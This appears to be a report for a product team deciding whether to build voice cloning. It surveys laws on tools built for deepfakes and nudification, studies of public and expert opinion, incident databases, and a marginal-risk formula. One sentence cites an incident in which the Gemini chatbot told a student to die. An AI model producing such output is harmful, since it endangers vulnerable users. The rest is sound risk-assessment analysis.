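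The NO FAKES Act, a bill that members of both houses of the US Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would create a national right over digital copies of a person's voice and likeness. Its rule on tools resembles the copy-protection law. A company would be liable for a product that it "primarily designed" to make unauthorised copies, that has little other commercial use, or that it markets for this purpose. But the April 2025 text applies to copies of one or more "specifically identified" individuals, so it would probably cover a tool built to imitate one famous singer but not a tool that can imitate anybody. That seems backwards if the worry is fraud, since most victims of fraud are not famous. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

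### The EU's ban on nudifiers

The EU has the most detailed test. The European Commission's original proposal in November 2025 did not include the ban on nudifiers, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Council, which represents the member governments, and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026. The Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* press release.

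The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

A provider (the company that puts the system on the market or into service) breaks the law if making this material is the system's "intended purpose". It also breaks the law if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the provider has no "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to prevent it and to correct misuse.

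A general-purpose image editor can therefore fall under the ban even if nobody designed it to undress people. People used such a tool in Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce sexualised pictures of real people. A company in this position could defend itself under *Sony v. Universal* by pointing to its customers' legitimate uses of the product, but under the EU ban it has to point to its safeguards.

The recitals, which explain the law's aims, give examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse and letting people report it. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must also account for foreseeable attempts to get around them.

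When users defeat the safeguards, the provider must take whatever corrective measures are reasonable given how it released the system, which gives providers of downloadable models some leeway. This could reward a developer for choosing a release that it can't correct later. The developer still needs adequate safeguards at release, and much will depend on what counts as a "significant technical modification". If a third party publishes a small add-on that removes the safeguards, and anyone can attach it in five minutes, a regulator could reasonably decide either way, because the add-on took skill to write but takes none to use.

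The EU also struck out uses in its own way. Its ban doesn't cover cartoonish pictures, nudes of people who don't exist, or partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts. Virtual try-on and medical simulations remain lawful if they show no intimate parts or the person has agreed, and doctors can use such tools on a patient who can't consent, for instance in an emergency. A company may even sell a system intended to make sexual images of real people if it has a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

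People and organisations that use a system break the law only if their purpose is to make the banned material, so an accidental result doesn't count. Under the recitals, providers may also still develop the technical capability, so a company could build a nudifier, keep it on a server and comply with this ban.

The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Providers risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The law firm Cooley points out that systems already on the market are not exempt. On the first day, the Commission asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudifiers off their services. It also published draft guidelines on how the ban works, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies have to comply before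 the guidelines are final.

Nine of the ten most popular nudifier websites were still accessible in the EU when the ban came into force, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). This evidence comes far too early to show that the ban has failed, but a clear legal test doesn't take such sites offline by itself.

The ban also covers audio, so our speech team should pay attention to it. If a user uploads a recording of a colleague and types a sexual script, the output might count as realistic audio of an identifiable person in sexually explicit activity. Regulators might decide that speaking a script doesn't count as such activity, but this misuse is easy to foresee, and a filter for sexual text costs much less than a court case.

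### The British offence

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made it a crime to build the tool at all. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). The relevant section has been in force since 29 June.

A person commits the offence by making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply something "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". A court decides whether someone has done this by what a reasonable person would conclude, "having regard to all the circumstances". Labelling an app "for artistic purposes only" doesn't protect its developer if the app's advertisements show classmates being undressed. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Directors who consent to or connive in a company's offence are also guilty, and the law covers British nationals and companies that act abroad.

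Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they "took all reasonable steps" to stop people from using the tool without the consent of the person in the picture. Separate defences cover police work, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator. Internet providers that only carry or store the tool for others also have some protection.

The offence doesn't cover voice cloning, because a purported intimate image has to look like a photograph or film of the person. That definition comes from *Other provision about use of, or access to, data*, a part of an earlier Act. A related offence on *Child sexual abuse image-generators* would cover possessing a tool as well as making or supplying one, but it is not yet in force, according to the official legislation website. In October the Home Office published police guidance called *Making or supplying purported intimate image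 generators* (2026).

The EU can act against a general-purpose image editor simply because its provider left out reasonable safeguards. A British court would consider safeguards only after finding that a reasonable person would see the editor as made or supplied for creating fake intimate images. However, someone in Britain who builds a nudifier can be guilty even if they never release it.

### The same two tools under each test

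The table below applies each test to a public service that clones any voice from an upload and to a dedicated nudifier. For the laws on copyright, eavesdropping and chemicals, it keeps each test's form but replaces the original harm with cloning a voice or digitally undressing someone without consent.

| Test | What it measures | Public voice cloning | Dedicated nudifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sony v. Universal* | Possible lawful uses | Passes easily | Might pass, if use by consenting adults is substantial |
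| *MGM v. Grokster* | The seller's intent, often shown by marketing | Passes unless the seller promotes impersonation | Fails if the seller promotes undressing strangers |
| Copy-protection law | Design, other commercial uses, marketing | Probably passes | Fails |
| Eavesdropping law | What the design is mainly useful for | Probably passes | Fails |
| Schedule 1 | Whether legitimate uses are few | Too many uses to qualify for the list | Qualifies, with a small supply for medicine |
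| ELVIS Act | Primary purpose or function | Unclear | Probably fails |
| NO FAKES Act (April 2025 text) | Design, other uses and marketing, for specific people | Probably passes | Unclear, since it works on anyone |
| EU ban | Purpose, or foreseeable misuse without safeguards | Passes if it reliably blocks sexual audio | Fails |
| UK offence | Apparent purpose, with a defence for safeguards | Outside the law | Fails |

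A nudifier does badly on almost every test, so a developer who is offered one hardly needs to choose between the tests. Voice cloning does well on tests that count uses, but worse under the EU approach if we apply it to impersonation instead of sexual material. Cloning the voice of someone who hasn't agreed is a foreseeable and reproducible result of an upload button, and a tick-box doesn't reliably prevent it. The upload button therefore fails this test, while cloning with a live check might pass if the check works.

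Another weakness of tests that depend on the word "primarily" is that they count good and bad uses but ignore how much each one matters. If 9,900 of the team's customers make audiobooks and 100 commit fraud, the product is primarily for audiobooks on any sensible count. But that count doesn't show how much money the 100 stole, or whether the 9,900 would have been just as happy with a preset voice.

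The tests also need different evidence. Actual use can't be measured until after launch. Marketing is easy to observe, but a company can easily change it without changing the product. Design and safeguards are the best things to examine at the proposal stage, because engineers can inspect a design and try to break a safeguard.

The team could therefore apply the EU's question to the upload button and write down whether an ordinary user can copy someone who hasn't agreed, and what would reliably stop it. If the only safeguard is the terms of service, the team should require the live check for the public and let only the clinics use old recordings.

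## Asking people about benefits and harms

The speech team knows from its list of uses who might want voice cloning, but not how much they want it or how it would harm other people. The team can find out more by surveying the public, questioning experts, having a language model list possible harms, and reading records of past incidents. None of these is enough by itself. For instance, a survey of 300 people chosen at random in the UK probably wouldn't include anyone with motor neurone disease.

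### Surveys of the public

People who assess a technology often forget to ask what happens if nobody builds it. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) put this question to 295 people in the United States, recruited online from five ethnic groups and two age groups.

Each participant read about an imaginary AI system much like the chatbots and image generators of the time, and about a far more capable one five to ten years later. Participants listed tasks for both systems and picked the task they thought AI would change most. They described how using AI for this task would help people, how someone could misuse it, and what would happen if it worked badly. Then they imagined that nobody ever used AI for the task, and described what people would lose and gain. For each of these effects, they rated its size and named the groups that would feel it most. They did all this before saying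 whether developers should build AI for the task.

The median participant took 25 minutes, and the researchers paid $9.67 an hour. A small company can afford a sample of this size, which costs about $1,200 before the recruitment platform's fees.

83% of participants said developers should build the application they had picked. This is weak evidence about risky features, because people had chosen their own examples, often in medicine, education or research. The harm participants expected from not having the technology predicted their answers better than the benefit they expected from having it.

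Our team can use this by asking "What would you do without it?" as well as "What would you gain?" A podcaster might be enthusiastic about cloning his voice to fix a misread line, but admit that without the clone he would spend two minutes rerecording the line. Barry, who cloned his voice after illness damaged it, doesn't have that option. In the survey, 17% of participants could think of no harm from leaving their chosen use undeveloped.

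However, the correlation may exist because people who like AI in general say that losing any particular use of it would be terrible. Of the participants who rejected their chosen use, 55% also thought that the imaginary present-day system shouldn't exist, compared with 14% of the whole sample. A team that runs a survey like this should therefore also ask about AI in general, to distinguish objections to voice cloning from objections to all AI.

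The public may also overlook the harm that worries the team most. When Mun and colleagues asked about misuse, 13% of participants mentioned manipulation but only 4% mentioned helping criminals. Most participants weren't thinking about anything like voice cloning, so more people would surely mention crime if asked about the team's product. Even so, the team should probably ask about fraud directly, after hearing what people say unprompted.

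A follow-up survey used fixed examples. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Why (Not) Use AI?*, asked 100 people about five AI systems that would do a human's job and another 97 about five that would help with personal health. Participants said whether developers should build each system, explained why, described what would change their minds, and said whether they would use it. The researchers published average scores, which convert to these percentages:

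| AI system | Should be developed | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| IT support specialist | 83% | 89% |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% |
| Interviewer who decides eligibility for government support | 58% | 61% |
| Lawyer | 52% | 56% |
| Elementary school teacher | 38% | 43% |
| Nutrition planner | 93% | 85% |
| Healthier food suggestions | 90% | 79% |
| Summaries of personal health information | 89% | 80% |
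| Lifestyle coach | 81% | 70% |
| Medical advice before seeing a doctor | 67% | 62% |

Asking people whether an AI should exist and asking whether they would use it measure different things. Many people would let someone build an AI telemarketer that they would not use themselves, while slightly more people would use an AI teacher than thought it should exist. Voice cloning could easily produce the second pattern, since a person might enjoy copying a friend's voice and still wish that nobody could copy theirs.

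The conditions under which participants would change their minds are probably the most useful part for a developer. Across the ten systems, 53% of answers mentioned how well the system worked, 40% how people would use it, and 36% its effects on society. For the systems that would replace workers, effects on society came up most often. One participant suggested a narrower version of the eligibility interviewer without any help, saying they would accept it if it only screened applications and left the decisions to someone else.

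These percentages are rough because a language model sorted the written answers, and it agreed least with human readers on which answers concerned society. The conditions are also hypothetical, since nobody went back to participants with an improved AI teacher to see whether they would now approve of it.

About 7% of answers gave no condition. Some participants objected on principle, for instance because they thought children need human contact. This kind of reasoning was most common for the AI teacher, appearing in 30% of explanations, and was associated with rejection. If someone tells our team that copying a dead man's voice is wrong however good the copy sounds, a better speech model won't satisfy her. The team should record her objection as she stated it, not classify it under "quality concerns".

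### Expert panels

Experts know things that the public doesn't, such as how fraudsters choose their victims. But if the team puts a group of experts in a room, the most senior or talkative will tend to decide the group's answer. The Delphi method avoids this by collecting answers anonymously over several rounds. After each round, the organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons behind them, and the experts can revise their own.

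Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a large study of this kind in three rounds between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, each with at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research. They invited some directly, asked participants to nominate colleagues, and let others volunteer. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

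The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to cyberattacks, and for most questions they rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. This let them indicate that a risk will probably be minor but could be terrible, which they couldn't do with a single score. They did this once assuming that nobody takes further precautions against AI risks and once assuming that companies and governments take sensible, affordable ones. They also rated who was most vulnerable and who was most responsible. For these ratings, Saeri and colleagues declared a consensus only if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% fell exactly on it.

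On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if no further precautions were taken. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable. With precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. The experts judged users and the general public the most vulnerable, and they assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other rule-makers.

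These probabilities are beliefs, and the way the researchers recruited the panel may have inflated them. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and each expert rated the risks closest to their own work. Saeri and colleagues also point out that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. Showing the panelists each other's answers can't correct any bias they all share.

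One of the study's 24 risks was harm to AI systems, but the scale for rating harm had no category for them. The experts struggled to fit this risk into the form, and the researchers warn against taking its low ratings as a sign that it is unimportant. If our team's form has rows only for customers, the company and "society", people could have the same trouble rating harm to a woman whose voice a stranger has copied.

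The panel also rated only harms. A panel of fraud investigators and security researchers assessing voice cloning would do the same even if the form asked about benefits, because few of them have met a patient who lost his voice. The team needs speech therapists on the panel too.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) gives experts more opportunity to talk. Each expert first studies a question alone and privately writes down the lowest plausible answer, the highest plausible answer, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. A facilitator shows the group everyone's numbers without names. The experts discuss the evidence and their differences, then each privately makes a second estimate. The facilitator averages the second estimates, so the experts don't have to agree.

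Suppose our team asks how many of the next 1,000 clones made from uploaded recordings will copy someone who hasn't agreed. An engineer's best guess is 10 and a fraud investigator's is 150. They then discover that the engineer was counting only fraud, while the investigator included teenagers imitating their teachers. Once they agree on what to count, the engineer raises his estimate to 90. Much of their disagreement came from interpreting the wording differently, so averaging their original estimates would have combined answers to two different questions.

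The protocol works best for questions like this one, whose answer is a number that someone can check later. It is less helpful for deciding how bad it is to have one's voice copied as a joke. Discussion also brings back some of the social pressure that Delphi removes, although the private second estimate limits it. A small team could reasonably use IDEA for the three or four numbers it needs to weigh benefits against harms, and interviews for the rest.

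### Harm lists written by language models

A language model can list fifty possible harms faster than a developer can arrange a meeting to ask people about them. Several tools try to produce more useful lists than a chatbot gives when simply asked. AHA!, from 2023, starts from a planned use of AI and tells short stories about how it could go wrong for particular groups of people. A language model or paid crowd workers fill in the harm in each story. Farsight, from 2024, works inside the software that developers use to try out an AI application. It uses the developer's instructions to the model to find reports of past incidents with similar wording and to suggest uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit.

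A tool that lists possible harms can prompt a developer to think about people they would otherwise have overlooked. But a fluent list looks equally convincing whether the harms on it are common, rare or impossible. A developer who receives a long list still has to work out which harms matter, and may stop looking for ones it missed.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) ties the suggestions more closely to real incidents. A developer describes a product, and a language model labels it by eight features, such as the technology, the industry, the intended users and the type of output. The system scores each of 2,034 past incidents by how many features it shares with the product and how similar the descriptions are, then shows the five best matches. A language model explains how something similar could happen with the new product, and the developer can correct the explanation and the risk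 ratings.

In tests, the matching method beat a generic one in 86% of comparisons. But a language model judged the comparisons, with only a sample checked against human opinion, and a language model also supplied the relevance scores used to train the system. The test therefore shows that the system is good at choosing incidents that a language model finds relevant, which may not be the ones that would have warned a developer in time.

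The researchers also watched 21 people familiar with AI use the system. Participants considered a wider range of risks and relied more on evidence to justify their judgments. They also identified gaps in the eight features, and Tang and colleagues added 13 more in response, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. The original features described the product's users but not other people it might hurt, which would have excluded almost every victim of voice cloning.

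Comparing a list with recorded harms is a tougher test. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) did this for lists written by people. The researchers collected about 460,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and most of those sections contained nothing substantive, often because the developer had left the template blank. They extracted 2,863 distinct risks from the rest and compared them with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and with 869 real incidents.

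Developers mostly wrote about technical limitations, safety and bias. Researchers mostly wrote about governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together accounted for fewer than 15% of the incidents. Both groups underrepresented malicious use and misinformation, which made up the largest share of incidents. Rao and colleagues think this is because such harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour.

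That is a problem for a team considering voice cloning, because developers tend to leave out the kind of harm that worries the team most. Language models learn from what people have written, so they may well leave out the same harms, although this study didn't test any generated lists. Either way, the team should write its own list before asking a model for additions. Otherwise, everyone will spend the meeting discussing the model's ideas. For each new harm, someone should say who gets hurt, what the attacker does at each step, and whether it has ever happened.

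### Records of past incidents

Incident records describe events that someone reported as having happened. The team can search databases such as the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository for cases of voice cloning and of older, similar attacks, such as phone scams that didn't use AI. For each case, it should note who used the tool, who was hurt, how the attacker got the recording, and what stopped the attack or would have stopped it. It can then group the cases by method and identify which methods its own product would make easier.

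The count of incidents is less reliable. A victim who loses money to a cloned voice may never learn that the voice was fake, or may be too embarrassed to tell anyone, and even those who report the fraud can seldom say which company's software the caller used. The team also can't turn the count into a rate without knowing how many people used voice cloning harmlessly. Nobody keeps a comparable database of benefits, such as a man using a cloned voice to get through a phone call with his bank.

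Whoever compiles a database decides whose harm to include. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of failures by chatbots and similar text systems, covers failures that could harm the company deploying the system. That is sensible for companies that want to protect themselves, but a woman who loses her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice wouldn't appear in it.

Categories can exclude people too. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) checked an expert ranking of security risks in language models against a large set of incidents. It set aside 2,394 incidents, more than a third of those labelled, as outside the ranking's scope. Many of these involved real harm, such as face recognition misidentifying people, but no weakness in a language model. A team that borrows a list of categories should therefore read the cases that don't fit any of them.

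The most thorough evidence on whose harms companies leave out comes from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). Companies with shares listed in the United States must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers gathered 9,001 incidents from three databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare what the company that provided or used the system said about that type of risk before and after the incident.

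In half of these cases, the company did not mention that type of risk before or after. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as false output and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and damage to the supply of news. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

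Fraud lies between these extremes, with 42% of incidents undisclosed. In most of those cases someone had misused the AI system, for instance to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook, so the losses usually fell on the victims rather than the company. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies disclose harms in their filings mainly when those harms threaten to cost them something. They inferred this without observing the costs directly, but it fits the pattern well.

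Disclosure has also improved a lot. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that companies never mentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For harms to whole groups, such as discrimination and toxic content, it fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since. The share barely changed for harms to society, however, and a company that mentions a type of risk may do so in one vague sentence.

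These filings exist to inform investors, so nobody should expect them to list everyone who might be harmed. But a product team that asks its lawyers and finance staff what could go wrong will probably get a similar list, full of lawsuits and outages. That list can help the team estimate what the feature might cost the company, but it is close to useless for finding out what the feature might do to a stranger.

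### Sellers, customers and the people they copy

Both of the main biases in this kind of research come from asking whoever is easiest to reach. To learn about benefits, a company asks the people who want to sell the feature and the customers who have asked for it. To learn about harms, it asks customers again, because it has their email addresses but no similar list of the people whose voices customers will upload.

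To correct a rosy account of the benefits, someone with no stake in the sale should interview patients directly, including patients who tried cloning and gave it up. Having a second person write up the harms, as in the review at the proposal stage, does little to correct that account. The interviewer should ask what patients used last week and what they did when it failed, because people describe recent use more accurately than they predict future use. Public statements are slanted in the same way on a larger scale. Allmendinger and colleagues observe that companies describe the benefits of AI as shared with all of society, while their filings list the risks to their investors.

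If the team polls only its customers, it will also probably find more support than there is among the people those customers might copy. All of our team's customers use generative AI, and in the 2025 survey by Mun and colleagues, people who often used it were more willing to see the systems built. Women and other participants who weren't men were less willing.

Asking users about harm doesn't solve the problem, even when they answer conscientiously, because the harm may fall on someone else. A user who uploads a recording to copy a woman's voice sees a convenient tool with a tick-box, and she may not find out until a stranger has used the copy to get money from her mother. Mun and colleagues did ask participants in the 2024 survey to name the groups that each use would harm. This helps, but guessing what other people would mind isn't the same as asking them.

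A simple experiment could show how much people's approval of a feature depends on whether they imagine using it or having it used on them. The team would describe the same voice-copying feature to two random halves of a sample, then ask one half to imagine copying someone's voice and the other half to imagine learning that a colleague had copied theirs. If 70% of the first half and 30% of the second approved, much of the support would depend on which role people imagined.

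*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* by Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025), a guide for people who build AI, includes this question: could the system harm people whether it fails or succeeds? For voice cloning, the question draws attention to the person whose voice is copied. Much of the usual testing looks for failures, so it can miss the harm done when a clone works well enough to fool a grandmother.

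### A protocol for voice cloning

Our team could question all the relevant groups with a few dozen interviews and one survey. No study has tested this protocol, so we should treat the details as a starting point.

Someone other than the proposer should write a one-page description of three versions: preset voices only, voice cloning with a live check of the speaker, and voice cloning from any recording. Every interviewee gets the same page. The interviewer asks open questions before mentioning any particular harm, and brings up the generated list and the incident records only at the end.

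| Whom to ask | What to ask |
|---|---|
| People who have lost or are losing their speech, and speech therapists | What do you use now? What can't you do with a preset voice? How old are your recordings, and could you still read a sentence aloud? |
| Customers who have asked for the upload button | Whose voice do you want to copy? How would you show that this person agrees? What will you do if we say no? |
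| People who don't use the product but whose voices are easy to find, such as voice actors, teachers and people who post videos | Who may copy your voice, and for what? How should they ask you? What would you want us to do if someone didn't ask? |
| People whom a caller has deceived with a copied voice, and their families | What made you believe the voice? What did it cost you besides money? What might have stopped you in time? |
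| Bank fraud staff, police and victim-support workers | How often do you see copied voices, and how can you tell? Which of the three versions would make your work harder? |

The interviewer finishes by asking everyone which of the three versions the company should build, what would change their mind, and what would happen to them if it built none. About eight people per group would be a reasonable start, with more if the last interviews still turn up new problems. The company should pay participants and recruit fraud victims through a support organisation that can help if the interview upsets them.

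After the interviews, the team can survey a few hundred members of the public, using the split between copying and being copied. It can then ask a small expert panel about any numbers still in dispute.

The team should report each group's results separately. If all eight patients want voice cloning from old recordings and all eight voice actors oppose an upload button open to anyone, an average would make the public look evenly divided. The separate answers suggest that both groups might accept a service that only speech clinics can use, and the team can ask them about it.

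## Weighing benefits against harms when others may build it anyway

In the interviews, the speech team heard from patients who want voice cloning and voice actors who fear it, and collected a few disputed numbers. That isn't enough to decide whether to build the upload button, partly because other companies already sell voice cloning. Some patients would get their voices back without the team's help, and some criminals would copy voices anyway. The team has to work out how much its own release would add to the benefits and the harms.

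### A calculation with six numbers

Let B be the value that legitimate users would get from the full version, and H the harm the team expects people to do with it. If the team built nothing, people would still get a share q of that benefit from other tools, and would still do a share r of that harm with them. The release therefore adds only B(1 − q) of benefit and H(1 − r) of harm, and the full version is worth:

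B(1 − q) − H(1 − r)

The second term is the marginal harm. In the earlier example, a release raised voice frauds from 100 to 120 a year. If criminals used the team's tool for 100 of those 120, then 80 of the 100 would have happened anyway, so r is 0.8.

A narrower version keeps a share s of the benefit and a share h of the harm, so it is worth:

sB(1 − q) − hH(1 − r)

Not building is worth zero, because it changes nothing.

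As an imaginary example, suppose B is 100 and H is 300, in any common unit, with q at 0.6 and r at 0.8. The full version adds 40 of benefit and 60 of harm, so it is worth −20. Suppose a live check of the speaker keeps 90% of the benefit (s = 0.9) and only 10% of the harm (h = 0.1). The narrower version then adds 36 of benefit and 6 of harm, so it is worth +30. On these figures the team should build the narrower version, but if it could only build the full version, it should build nothing.

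With a weak safeguard, the team would be better off building nothing. If the check is easy to fool and 70% of the harm gets through, the narrower version adds 42 units of harm and is worth −6.

The value of r matters even more, at least for the full version. This table keeps the other imaginary figures and changes only r.

| Share of the harm that would happen anyway (r) | Full version | Narrower, strong safeguard (h = 0.1) | Narrower, weak safeguard (h = 0.7) |
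|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −110 | +21 | −69 |
| 0.7 | −50 | +27 | −27 |
| 0.8 | −20 | +30 | −6 |
| 0.9 | +10 | +33 | +15 |
| 0.99 | +37 | +36 | +34 |

The full version's benefits equal its harms when r is about 0.87, but r is the hardest of the six numbers to know. To tell 0.8 from 0.9, the team would have to know what thousands of strangers, many of them criminals, would have done if its product didn't exist. Two honest people could easily disagree by that much and reach opposite conclusions about whether to release the full version.

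But they wouldn't need to settle the disagreement if the team had a strong safeguard. With h at 0.1, the narrower version is worth building in every row, and would be worth +6 even if r were zero. The team can also measure h fairly directly by paying people to try to beat the safeguard. So it should probably spend more time testing the safeguard than arguing about r.

In this calculation, s is a share of the value, not of the users. Patients like Barry, who have only old recordings, would fail a live check. There may be few of them, but they have a lot to lose. If they accounted for half the benefit that the release adds, s would be 0.5 and the narrower version would be worth +14 instead of +30. That would still be better than not building, but it would strengthen the case for a service for clinics.

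### What the fraud figures measure

Fraud is the part of H that people have tried hardest to count. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center included a section on AI for the first time in its report on 2025, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). Victims filed 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, including $632 million from investment fraud.

Only a small part of the total clearly involves copied voices. Distress scams, in which a caller poses as a relative in an emergency, cost victims more than $5 million. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* adds that criminals also use cloned voices to back up fake emails from a chief executive. Businesses lost more than $30 million to email fraud that they linked to AI, and some investment frauds used AI-generated audio in fake celebrity endorsements, but the loss totals for these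 two categories don't show how often cloned voices were used.

These sums are small next to fraud as a whole. The complaint center, known as IC3, lists $3 billion in losses from business email fraud in 2025, and the losses linked to AI are about 1% of that. Distress scams make up about 0.02% of the $20.9 billion that all victims reported. Someone who wanted to build the upload button could fairly say that voice cloning looks like a minor tool of fraud.

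However, the FBI's count has the same gaps as other incident records. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) suggests that most victims don't tell the federal government. In a survey of 5,173 US adults, only 13% of the scams they described had reached the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement. Gallup estimates that scams cost Americans $68 billion in 2025, and 12% of the scams in the survey reportedly involved AI or a deepfake. That would put losses from AI scams at about $8 billion, but only if they cost as much on average as other scams. Gallup also didn't ask about voice cloning separately, and some victims may blame AI for something a human did.

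The Consumer Federation of America estimated losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation scaled up the FBI's data to account for unreported crimes. Its estimate for AI-enabled fraud is about seven times the FBI's, and its estimate for all online crime is larger than the FBI's total by the same factor. The $6.3 billion figure therefore probably reflects how often victims report crimes more than it reflects the effect of AI.

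The estimates for AI-enabled fraud therefore differ by a factor of seven or more, and none of them isolates voice cloning or shows whose software the criminals used. They also leave out much of the harm. In Gallup's survey, 73% of people in the affected households said the scam had hurt their mental health. The median loss was $500, but 58% of households earning less than $80,000 a year described the loss as a moderate or severe hardship.

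To find r, the team has to estimate how many of the frauds would have succeeded without its tool. Even a perfect count of the frauds wouldn't be enough, because callers were pretending to be grandsons in jail long before anyone could clone a voice, and a frightened grandmother on a bad line may be fooled by a rough likeness.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to do this. The researchers break an attack into steps, estimate each step for attackers without language models using past rates, case studies and incident reports, and then estimate what the models add. For a distress scam, the steps might be finding a target, getting a recording of the relative, making a convincing call and collecting the money. A cloning tool mostly helps with the call, so the team would change that estimate and leave the others roughly the same.

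The researchers also tested whether a cybersecurity expert was really checking their numbers. They sent him twelve probabilities to review, having falsified three of them and the reasoning behind them. Our team could test its fraud expert the same way.

### A framework for marginal risk

Researchers usually speak of marginal risk instead of marginal harm. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk, based on how computer security experts analyse threats. They designed the steps for general-purpose models whose weights anyone can download, but the steps work just as well for a single feature.

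| Step | What the speech team might write |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A caller copies a young man's voice from a video and asks his grandmother for bail money. |
| Describe the existing risk | Callers already do this with no AI, or with other companies' clones. |
| Describe the existing defences | Banks question unusual transfers, and some families agree on a password. |
| Look for evidence of marginal risk | Our version needs less skill than a downloaded model, and we don't know whether it copes better with noisy recordings. |
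| Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk | Banks can stop accepting voices as proof of identity, but families can't easily check every call. |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | We assume that most scammers can already use a downloaded model. |

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could still be right, but they weren't enough by themselves to show that open models had increased the risk.

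They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that searches automatically for security flaws, because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it to be considerable for fake nude images, even though people had made such images for years with Photoshop and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. People could adapt open models to depict a specific person, then share the adapted models with others who had no technical skill. The models ran on an ordinary laptop or even a phone, so withdrawing them wasn't feasible.

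The second case shows why "people could already do this" doesn't establish that r is high. Photoshop made fake nudes possible, but making them took more time and skill than most teenagers with a grudge have. Similarly, criminals could always have hired a professional impressionist to imitate somebody's grandson, but few did.

Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits, count what people lose if the developer refuses, or cover risks that nobody has thought of. The formula above crudely accounts for the first two, but not the third.

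*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing each open model with the tools people already have, but notes that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. It also recommends testing again after a material change in the training data, the model's abilities or the form of release. Our team, for example, would have good reason to estimate r again if a new version needed three seconds of audio instead of thirty.

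### "Someone else will build it"

A salesperson might argue that r is close to 1 because anyone can already clone a voice, so the team's refusal protects nobody and only loses customers.

This argument is sometimes right. In the imaginary example, the full version would be worth +25 if r were 0.95. But people who make the argument tend to apply it only to the harms. If other companies will supply the criminals anyway, they will probably supply many of the patients too, so q should rise along with r. If the two are equal, the formula becomes (1 − q)(B − H). More competitors bring this value closer to zero, but it stays negative whenever the harm exceeds the benefit.

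The argument works only if the means to do harm are much easier to get elsewhere than the benefit is. With H at three times B, the share of the harm that the release adds must be less than a third of the share of the benefit it adds. This could be true of voice cloning. A fraudster will put up with an awkward program from an obscure website, but a man who is losing his speech may need something that works the first time. However, ElevenLabs already gave Barry his voice for free, so patients may not depend on our team either.

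It also matters whether someone else has already built the capability or is only expected to. The team can test a rival's existing product, but has to rely on a forecast for a future one. Even if the forecast is correct, the team's tool could be in use before the rival's is released. If the team's tool would be in use for five years, and a rival will release an equivalent after one, then r might be 0 in the first year and 0.9 in each of the other four. The average is 0.72, which is well short of 0.87.

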